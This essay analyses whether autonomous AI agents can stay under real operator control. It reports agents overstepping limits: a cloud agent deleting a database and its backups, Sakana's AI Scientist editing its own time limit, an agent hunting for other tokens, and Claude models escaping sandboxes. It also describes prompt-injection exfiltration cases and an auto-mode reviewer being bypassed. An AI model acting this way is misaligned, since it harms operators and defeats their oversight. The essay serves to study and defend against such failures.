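# Whether broad autonomy for AI agents can be combined with real operator control

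## Agents, operators and what counts as control

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages, changing files or spending money, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Companies now let agents work for hours at a time with access to accounts and data, often several agents at once, while a person or an organisation remains nominally in charge. Whether they can still control the agents is partly a question of evidence and partly one of definition, because "control" covers several things that usually occur together but can occur separately.

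In a hypothetical case, a software company rents servers, databases and storage from a cloud provider through twelve accounts, and pays for a good deal that nobody uses any more. One evening an engineer gives an agent the passwords to all twelve accounts, tells it to clear out whatever is unused before morning, and goes to bed. At 1:40 the agent notes in its log that nothing has read from a certain database for 80 days, and marks the database as unused. It deletes the database at 2:10 and the last of the backups at 2:40. The agent's stop button works all night, but the engineer is asleep and doesn't read the log until 7:00. At 8:00 the finance department tells the engineer that the database held billing records it opens once a quarter.

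The engineer, with the company behind her, is the agent's operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets an agent its task and has the job of directing and stopping it. The agent's autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding or checking each step, and on this night it did everything that way. Security is a separate matter and means resistance to outsiders who try to misuse the agent or its access. No outsider was involved in the loss of the billing records, so the engineer lost control without a security failure. A security failure could also have made her lose control. For example, a stranger able to place a file in the company's storage might have tried prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads in order to turn it from its operator's purpose.

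She also could not have read the agent's plan before going to bed, because it did not exist yet. An ordinary clean-up script contains its rule in advance (delete any server idle for 30 days, say), so a colleague can read the rule and object. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." The agent works out its course of action while it runs, so beforehand a person can inspect only the system that will generate the plan. Foster gives an example similar to the engineer's case, in which an agent watching a cloud deployment detects an anomaly and starts new resources and diagnostic tools, and the cost becomes visible only after the budget is gone.

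### Autonomy as a design decision

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, researchers grade autonomy in at least three ways: by how well the agent performs tasks, by the agent's role in relation to its user, or by the role left to the user. Grading by task performance conflates autonomy with capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates the two by defining autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without its user's involvement. It argues that a developer can choose that extent for any given set of capabilities. A very able agent therefore has little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

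Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned the same idea into a procedure for ExxonMobil, their employer. Reviewers rate what a system can do on a five-level scale, then decide on a second scale how much of that to permit, given the risk, whether anyone can reverse the system's actions and who will answer for them. Zheng, Dong and colleagues compare the system to an employee who may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature. The company rated one of its data-engineering agents at a high level of capability and deliberately ran it at a lower level of permitted autonomy. Under this procedure, the capability rating caps the permission, so an organisation can grant an agent less autonomy than it could handle but not more.

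The five levels that Feng and colleagues propose start from the user's side and ask what role the user still has.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but waits for approval before carrying them out | Plan and direct the whole of the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user, on tasks of its own | Edit the plan directly, divide up the tasks, take over the agent's work at any time |
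| 3. Consultant | Leads the planning and the work over long periods, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | Comment, request changes, pause the agent and have it redo steps; there may be no direct takeover |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off | Name in advance the actions that need approval; approve or reject them |
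| 5. Observer | Plans, decides and works around obstacles by itself | Read the activity log; press an emergency off-switch |

In this table, Feng and colleagues use "operator" only for a user who directs the work personally, a narrower sense than the one used for the cloud agent. In the wider sense, the user in every row is an operator, including the observer, who has set the task and can shut the agent down. Going down the right-hand column, the user loses the ability to take over the work, then a say in the plan, and finally any influence except the ability to shut the agent down.

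The engineer was an observer, and she was not even observing while she slept. As an approver, she could have saved the records only if the cloud agent had asked her before deleting them. The agent had just classified the database as junk, and under that classification deleting it needed no approval. Feng and colleagues list it as an open question how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential.

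Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a single ladder also hides the variables that matter most for usefulness and risk. They propose three dimensions instead: how much authority the agent has to change things, how long its goals and credentials persist, and how directly its actions affect the live world. An agent working on a copy of the twelve accounts can be just as autonomous without doing harm. The records also survive if the agent has access to the live accounts but can only list deletions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) classifies deployed agents by the five roles and separately records which actions require approval, how users can see what the agent is doing, and how they can stop it.

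### Formal and effective control

The right-hand column of the table describes what a design permits, which the user may not be able to use in practice. Formal control is the recognised right, or the button, to approve, stop or reverse an agent's actions. Effective control is the practical ability to notice, understand and change those actions before it is too late.

The distinction is older than AI agents. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole, separates formal authority within a firm (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). Real authority depends on who has the information. A superior who is overloaded or short of time can keep the right to overrule a subordinate but seldom be able to use it well.

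An agent's operator is in a similar position. The engineer had formal control from evening to morning, but by 7:00 the agent had already done the damage. Zhu and Cai describe the underlying error as "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control." Control can also fail when there is still time to press the button. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may retain the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way of running essential services afterwards.

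### Five conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, examined what makes oversight effective, partly with the European Union's AI Act in mind, which requires it for high-risk systems. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions from that. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power) and the person knows about both the risk and the action (epistemic access), can carry the action out (self-control) and wants to (fitting intentions).

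Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives none. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option, and distinguish it from real but unattractive options, such as a button that halts an entire production line. The engineer had causal power over the database until 2:10, or until 2:40 counting the backups. After that she could stop the agent but could not recover the records.

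Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The log provided some of this knowledge. It correctly showed that nothing had read from the database for 80 days, but it omitted the crucial fact that finance used the database every quarter, which the engineer did not know either until finance told her. Even if she had been awake at 1:40 and seen the entry, she might well have approved of it.

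Self-control means that a person can settle on a course of action and follow it through, which takes attention as well as a sound state of mind. A sleeping engineer lacks it. Sitting up all night with the log would not have helped much, because a normal person's mind can wander when the work is uneventful. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles.

Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, which here means a real wish to prevent harm. The engineer presumably meant finance no harm, but if her targets reward a smaller cloud bill, she has a reason not to look closely at what the agent deletes. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in hiring, where one person may have to find the best candidates and also make sure the selection is fair. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) compares its advice on interfaces with the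 four conditions. It says designers may be unable to keep out people with bad intentions, though satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

The conditions come in degrees. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different amounts of power and knowledge. They do not try to settle how much is enough in a given context.

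They treat time pressure as something that weakens the four conditions on their list, not as a condition itself. A person with a few seconds to react cannot take in the situation, and a person whose override works only for a split second may have no causal power at all. For agents that run for hours, though, there is a good reason to count time as a fifth condition, because an operator can have power and knowledge at different times without ever having both at once. The engineer had the power to save the records until 2:40, but she did not know they were in danger until 8:00.

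Control requires a long enough intervention window, which is the time between the first sign of a wrong action and the point when nobody can undo it. Here it ran from 1:40 to 2:40. If the cloud provider had kept deleted backups for thirty days, the window would have been about thirty days, long enough even if nobody had noticed the loss until finance next looked for the data. The company would then have lost only a tedious morning, even with the same agent and the operator still asleep. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also lists enough time as a requirement, alongside enough information and a workable means of stopping. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them through a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and it includes too little reaction time among the ways of losing control.

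### Tracking and tracing

These five conditions concern the position of a person who may have to step in. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask instead what the system itself and the people around it have to be like. They wrote about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because someone whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that people control their actions when the actions come from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their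 own. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. A well-known image classifier failed this test. It used the snow in the background to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, although it had seemed to make no errors. The cloud agent failed in the same way. The engineer's reason for deleting something was that nobody needed it, but the agent went by read counts, which usually reflect need but are misleading for records that people open once a quarter.

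Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what its use may lead to, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them to account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, because no single person has both kinds of understanding. The same could easily be true of the clean-up, with the agent's vendor in the programmers' position and the engineer in the commanders'.

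Tracking and tracing are different from being able to press stop. A stop button acts on one run of a system at one moment, and only if somebody presses it. The engineer's stop button did not make the agent respond to what finance needed. Tracking depends on how the system would behave across a range of situations, and tracing depends on what people have understood beforehand, so both can hold while the responsible person is asleep or on another continent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly say that control does not require closeness in time or space, and they conclude that high autonomy can and should go together with human control.

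The account has weaknesses as a practical guide. A claim that a system tracks the right reasons is mostly about situations that have not happened yet, so an operator may first learn that it is false when the system deletes something it should not have. The account also leaves open whose reasons count, the engineer's or the finance department's. Good tracking reduces how often an operator needs to step in, but the five conditions are still needed for when tracking fails.

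*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies tracking to AI agents and adds that an agent can be right in every action and still go wrong. Its example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The agent declines each meeting for a decent reason, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students asking for supervision, which the leader would never have wanted. The agent has tracked what the paper calls proximal reasons, those close to the single action, but missed a distal one, the leader's commitment to mentoring. Reviewing each refusal separately would not reveal the pattern, and it would defeat the purpose of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour.

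Baum and colleagues therefore have the operator do much of the work before and after the run. The operator writes down the agent's purposes, its limits and when it must call a human, then inspects what happened and revises the document. Baum and colleagues concede that such paperwork can create an illusion of control. Inspection can also come too late. In the case of the billing records, it happens the morning after, so the written limit on any action that nobody can undo has to be right the first time.

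An operator can keep real control without checking each step, at least in favourable conditions. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), one operator left the coding and much of the technical review to agents. She alone decided what entered production and what the agents' work would add to the project's lasting context, and she kept production data out of their reach. She did not have to reconstruct every choice the agents made, but she needed to know what each reviewing agent had looked at and what conclusions its verdict could support, so adding another reviewer shifted part of the burden instead of removing it.

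That case involved one operator on one project, with a gate between the agents' work and anything that mattered. The cloud agent had no such gate. Foster also notes that a supervisor may be able to follow one agent in detail but not hundreds. The question is therefore for which tasks, with which powers and over how many agents at once an operator who does not check each step can still have the causal power, knowledge, self-control, right intentions and time to change what the agents do.

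## The argument that autonomy, security and control trade off, and the reply

There is a simple argument that an operator who stops checking each step must lose some control over the agent. It has four premises:

1. Delegating a task to an agent saves effort only to the extent that the operator does not attend to each of the agent's actions.
2. An operator controls an action only by attending to it or by setting a rule that covers it.
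3. An open-ended task leads to actions that no rule written beforehand covers.
4. Outsiders can turn an agent that reads untrusted content against its operator, so an agent with wide powers is insecure if nobody reviews its actions.

Suppose an operator saves effort by giving an agent an open-ended task. She leaves some actions unattended (premise 1), and some actions fall under no rule (premise 3). She does not control any action that is both unattended and outside the rules (premise 2), and an outsider may choose such actions (premise 4). More autonomy then means less control and less security, and the operator can regain them only by giving the agent the attention she was trying to save.

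The argument is incomplete, because the operator might attend only to the actions that no rule covers, which would save most of the effort and lose no control. The argument also needs the claim that nobody can reliably pick out those actions as they come up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves open whether that is true, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

### Where the premises come from

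Premise 1 and a version of premise 2 appear in *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society. Passi and Singh write that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action, and that oversight becomes nominal if users can see or control too little. They explain that a person who relies on a seatbelt or a navigation app delegates an action, but a person who gives an agent a goal also delegates discretion over how to reach it. The user then has to check the agent's assumptions and intermediate steps as well as its output. More reliable agents don't remove this difficulty, because people grow complacent about a system that is nearly always right. Passi and Singh do not conclude that control is impossible. They want designers to add friction at chosen points, where a user can inspect or stop the work, and builders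 and deployers to share oversight with the user.

The best-known statement of the conclusion is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that risks to people grow as users cede control. They grade agents on five levels by how much the model determines what a program does. The levels range from the model's output having no effect on what the program does next to the model writing and running new code. They then assess how each of fourteen values, such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency, fares as the level rises. They find that both benefits and risks grow for efficiency and assistance, but only risks grow for safety, security and privacy.

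Their reason on safety, which is close to premise 3, is that guardrails keep the limited scope people gave them, while the agent can create more and more processes outside it. On security, they note that developers of agents at the four lower levels control which code the agent can reach, so they can, for example, block communication with third parties. But an agent that writes its own code can open breaches that no developer foresaw.

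Mitchell and colleagues based this analysis on product marketing, news reports and earlier research. It shows which way they expect risk to move, but not how fast, or how much a good design could offset. Their recommendation is also narrower than the general trade-off. They oppose agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints" but accept semi-autonomous ones, so they may well accept a coding agent that runs its own programs within firm limits. They also cite a false alarm from 1980, when warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. This example strongly supports a human check before an irreversible act, but its support for checking every step is much weaker, and a defender of autonomy could cite it too.

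OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, gives a more ordinary example for premise 3. An agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the invoices keep moving. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing also commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would notice the new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because a renewal doesn't match its rules. The agent may infer that renewing serves its task and go ahead.

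### Prompt injection and two design rules

Premise 4 rests on a weakness in the large language models inside current agents. These models receive their operator's instructions and the content they are working on as one sequence of tokens (small chunks of text), and they cannot reliably rank instructions by their source. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection for attacks that exploit this, after SQL injection, in which text that a stranger types into a web form runs as part of a database command. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that anyone who can email a user can also email instructions to that user's assistant, such as a request to forward the password-reset messages and then delete them. He distinguishes this from jailbreaking, where somebody tricks a model into saying something that embarrasses its vendor. Developers who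 confuse the two tend to think prompt injection is not their problem.

The "lethal trifecta" in Willison's title is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. A single tool can provide all three. One connector for the code-hosting site GitHub let an agent open private repositories, read public issues (which anyone can file), and publish changes that others could see.

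Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of such attacks, but Willison calls that a failing grade because an attacker can try again with different wording. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of sixty attempts would succeed is about 95%. He therefore advises against giving one agent all three capabilities, and he thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing network requests. An injected instruction may still distort an answer, but it has far fewer ways to send data out. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, as saying that the setting has "some tradeoffs on functionality and utility" and is not meant for everyone.

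Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stolen data to harmful actions. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it changes things or communicates externally.

An agent that needs to process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and change systems or communicate externally must not run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message with hidden instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. The developer can let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real data, let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check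 each draft. An agent's abilities may also change during a session. For instance, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

Both rules turn premise 4 into a test that a developer can apply before building an agent. An agent can satisfy either rule and still have a lot of autonomy. For example, an agent without private data can browse the web overnight without supervision. But the developer gives up some of the agent's usefulness, since an assistant that reads only trusted mail can't answer a new customer. Premise 4 therefore supports a trade-off between autonomy, security and the range of jobs an agent can do, and an operator who accepts a narrower job can have both autonomy and security.

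The rules also don't address ordinary mistakes, as Meta says. The cloud agent that deleted the billing records had access to sensitive systems and could change them. If no stranger could place a file in the company's storage, the agent read nothing untrustworthy, so it would have satisfied the Rule of Two and still deleted the records.

How easily outsiders can hijack an agent has changed a good deal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the company's coding agent with an automated reviewer, a classifier that allows or blocks each action in place of a person. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. His *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) reports that, less than three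 weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got past the reviewer. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack worked in three of five runs, and that a variant worked in three of five and four of five.

Those samples are tiny, but the two results are compatible. Trajectory Labs' attackers had tuned their scenarios against an older Claude model, whereas Rehberger targeted this defence specifically. Premise 4 is only that outsiders *can* turn an agent, and a few successes are enough to support it. An operator deciding how much power to give an agent also needs to know how often attacks will succeed, and a low success rate for prepared attacks is weak evidence of how an attacker who adapts would fare.

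### The reply

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks the argument rests on a mistaken view that automation and human control are opposite ends of one scale. Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale of this kind in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help, at level 5 it carries out a suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. On such a scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replaces the scale with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both.

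Some designs belong in the other corners. Playing the piano is high in control and low in automation, which is what pianists want. An airbag is high in automation and low in control, because there is no time for a person to decide. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an account of the field, adds that the picture helps diagnose failures, since a design can fail through too much automation or too much control.

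A phone camera is one of Shneiderman's examples of combining high automation with high human control. It sets the focus and aperture and compensates for a shaking hand, but the user previews the picture and can tap the screen if the camera has focused on a bush instead of a friend. Another example is a device that gives pain relief after surgery. A plain drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A machine that sets doses from body sensors adds automation, but it can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger that the patient squeezes gives control, but it needs a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. In the design Shneiderman prefers, the patient squeezes the trigger, the machine works out a suitable dose within safe limits, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of the devices. The patient has more influence over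 the result than with the drip, even though the machine does far more.

Applied to agents, the reply is that operators can control goals, limits and outcomes and leave the steps to the agent. The operator says what she wants, sets what the agent may not do, checks the results and corrects them. She doesn't need to approve each step, just as a lift passenger doesn't need to approve each movement of the motor. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly says that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and does not require approval of every action.

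Anthropic supports this with records of how people use Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching the agent. That is plausible, and the interruptions suggest that many experienced users still pay attention, but they don't show that users catch the actions that matter. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare code before they release it.

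### The disputed premises

Both sides largely accept premise 1. Anthropic itself observes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The dispute over premise 4 is mostly about frequency. The important disagreement is over premises 2 and 3, which concern what counts as controlling an action and how much a rule can cover.

Premise 2 is false as written, because an operator can have effective control over an action that she did not attend to when it happened. The camera's user attends to none of the adjustments and follows no rule about them, but she looks at their combined effect while she can still easily change it. Similarly, a coding agent's work can wait in a draft until somebody tests it, and one review can cover hundreds of actions.

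This strengthens the reply, but only to a limited extent. The operator still has to notice the problem, either by looking or through an alarm, and an alarm is a rule that somebody wrote beforehand. Under the reply, attention can come later and in bulk, and good tracking, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, reduces the need for attention and rules but doesn't remove it.

Checking outcomes also works only if they reveal what went wrong. Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a team that tests agents on routine tasks in computational biology. Some agents appeared to finish a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. When nobody can undo an action, checking afterwards is too late, so premise 2 holds for such actions. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which adopts Shneiderman's two axes, gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise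 a market before any human can react, making human authority meaningless. Shneiderman also mentions such crashes, but adds that market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage. The two descriptions agree about the machines' speed, but in Shneiderman's the managers keep control because trades can often be reversed.

Premise 3 is also false if "covers" means only that a rule gives some answer. A rule that forbids everything except a short list of actions covers every action, including those nobody has imagined. OpenAI proposes a rule of this kind for the invoice agent, which would have authority only for its task and would send any new commitment to a person. The worry that agents act outside their guardrails applies mainly to rules that list what is forbidden and permit the rest.

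But a closed list also stops useful actions that nobody thought to include, and each stop either loses some work or requires the operator's attention. Actions on the list can still do harm. "Delete unused databases" covered the deletion of the billing records, which happened because the agent's test for "unused" was wrong. The agent must also be unable to change the rules. Passi and Singh recall that when the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, some experiments exceeded their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

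Premise 3 should therefore be weakened to say that, on an open-ended task, any rule written beforehand will let some harmful actions through, hold up some useful ones, or both. I would not expect this version to be controversial. How bad the problem is depends on the task. Shneiderman's successes are mostly devices such as lifts and thermostats, whose designers knew in advance nearly everything the machine would do. He says that complex, poorly understood tasks need both high control and high automation, and that they are still at the research frontier. His examples show that the single line is wrong as a general law, but they are much weaker evidence about an agent with passwords to twelve cloud accounts. He also gives no units for either axis and calls for research on objective measures, so it is hard to place a given agent on his chart.

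### A refund agent under three set-ups

The comparison is easier with money, because losses can be measured. An online shop, for example, might have an agent that reads customers' complaints and pays refunds. On a normal day 200 refunds are due, of which 180 are for less than $50 each and total about $3,600. A person needs two minutes to review a refund properly. The payment account holds $400,000, and a manager checks it every morning.

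| Set-up | Review time per day | Most the agent can wrongly pay out before a person steps in | What the operator knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every refund | 400 minutes | Close to nothing if the reviewer really reads; up to $400,000 if the reviewer clicks through | The reason for each refund, before the money leaves |
| Free up to $50 each and $5,000 a day | 40 minutes | $5,000 | The reason for each large refund; only the totals for small ones |
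| Unlimited | None | $400,000 | What has gone, the next morning |

The daily ceiling in the second row is essential. With only the $50 cap, an agent could empty the account in 8,000 refunds, which would take about two and a quarter hours at one refund a second. OpenAI's guide uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. A cap on each payment limits that effect only if the number of payments is also limited.

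With the ceiling in place, the operator saves six hours a day and knows the most she can lose. In that sense the reply is right, because she controls an outcome without checking the steps. But she does not control *which* small refunds the agent pays. A customer who discovers that it pays any claim under $50 that comes with a sad enough story can keep making such claims. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes something similar in Anthropic's experiments with an agent that ran an office vending machine. Employees talked the agent into steep discounts. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* gave away a PlayStation and lost more than $1,000, even though a second agent was by then acting as its chief executive. The losses stayed small mainly because the agent was running such a small business.

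The three set-ups also fail to protect a customer whose valid claim the agent turns down, because they control only the outcomes the operator has chosen to measure. A refusal moves no money, so it triggers neither the cap nor an approval, and a reviewer who reads every refund won't see it.

This agent has all three properties in the Rule of Two: it reads strangers' messages, has access to customer records and the payment system, and sends money. Meta would therefore require supervision of the second and third set-ups. The shop could instead have customers choose an order number and a reason from a menu, so that no free text reaches the agent. The agent would be much harder to manipulate, but useless for any complaint that isn't on the menu. Or the shop could accept a possible loss of $5,000 a day. The Rule of Two applies regardless of how large the loss could be, which makes it a better guide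 for private data than for small payments.

### Slack and limits

Requiring a person to approve every refund is less safe than it sounds. Meta warns that users may confirm blindly, and a person facing 200 requests a day is likely to do so. Compared with a reviewer who clicks through, the capped agent saves six hours and cuts the worst loss from $400,000 to $5,000. Effort saved and control both improve because the first design was bad enough to leave room for improvement in both.

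After that, saving more review time means accepting more exposure. Suppose the shop raises the cap to $200. Fifteen more refunds a day go through without review, which saves another half hour. If they average $100, the normal daily total rises to $5,100, so the ceiling has to rise too, perhaps to $7,000. This adds $2,000 a day of exposure. A better design could improve on this, for instance by holding small refunds for a day so that the manager can cancel them. She would probably notice if the total jumped from $3,600 to $5,000, but probably not if it included $200 of invented claims, because totals vary by that much anyway. To find those claims, she would have to go back to reading complaints.

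People on both sides tend not to distinguish slack from limits. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, by Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft, is a good example of slack in real systems. It defines autonomy as the fraction of consequential actions that an agent can carry out without human approval while security holds. The researchers started from an existing information-flow defence, which blocks unsafe actions by tracking where data came from. Such defences seem to trade usefulness for security because agents complete fewer tasks under them. The researchers built an agent that takes the security policy into account when it plans, so that it runs into the policy less often. On two standard benchmarks, this agent gained autonomy without losing usefulness. The slack was in the approvals that earlier agents had asked for but could have avoided.

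Better models can also move the limit itself. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Neither result rules out a limit, because both compare one design with another rather than with the best possible one. For the same reason, a badly designed agent doesn't prove that control and autonomy conflict.

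The trade-off applies more narrowly than the original argument claims, to actions that nobody can undo in time, that the rules permit, and that look ordinary when they happen. An operator can control these only by reviewing them beforehand, and she can't identify them without also reviewing many harmless ones. How much review this takes depends on how common irreversible actions are. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its business customers' agents appeared irreversible. If a system could reliably flag them, an operator could review every one and still leave more than 99% of actions unreviewed. However, the estimate comes from Claude's own classification of single actions, which didn't consider how they combined. It may also miss harm that changes nothing in a system, such as the disclosure of data that an agent has read, which a company cannot always undo,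 according to OpenAI's guide.

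## Limiting what an agent can do in advance

An operator who can't review an agent's actions as they happen can still decide beforehand which actions are possible. The billing records would have survived, for instance, if the cloud agent's passwords had let it list databases but not delete them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls this approach containment, meaning that the operator supervises what the agent can do instead of what it does. Such a limit works even when the operator isn't watching, and regardless of whether an outsider, a careless user or the model itself caused the bad action.

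The general rule in computer security is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task needs. An agent's access limits how much harm it can do, and that maximum is often called its blast radius. Anthropic says better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the blast radius keeps growing because companies give more capable agents more access.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

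A credential, such as a password or an access token, shows that an agent may use a system. An operator can restrict which systems the credential opens, what it permits there and how long it lasts. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, leaves the user's passwords in the computer's keychain and uses a token that has reduced rights and lasts for one session.

An agent can't leak a credential that it never holds. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included ordinary set-up steps, but it also asked the agent to read a file of cloud passwords and send it to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Filters that look for departures from the user's wishes couldn't detect the attack, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would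 have stopped this.

These limits require somebody to work out in advance what the task needs, and the agent gets stuck if they allow too little. With read-only access, the clean-up agent would have left the deleting to the engineer. Narrow credentials also fail if the agent can find broader ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. An expiry date limits how long a thief can use a token, but it does little against a fast mistake. The cloud agent needed only an hour to mark the database as unused and delete it with all its backups.

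### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files, restricts writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut requests for permission by 84%, so the tighter limit gave users more autonomy. The first version of Cowork ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and could access little of the real computer beyond the folder the user chose.

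Sandboxes take a lot of upkeep. Each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Cowork's virtual machine sometimes failed to start, which made the whole product unusable until Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine. Isolation also hid the agent from the monitoring software that companies run on their computers. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. An operator who relies on a sandbox may therefore find it harder to watch the agent and step in.

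Sandboxes tend to fail at the openings they permit. Cowork had to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its list of allowed destinations. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The standard isolation software did not fail, but the filter Anthropic had built itself let the files through because their destination was on the list. Anthropic now regards allowing an address as allowing everything that anyone can do there, and its new filter also checks whose key a request carries.

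Agents may also use gaps left by accident. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on Anthropic's November 2026 tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Even 3.1% is too high for an operator to leave a known gap open and trust the model not to use it. Mythos 5.2 also remarked more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, which according to Anthropic makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

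### Caps, staged actions and protected backups

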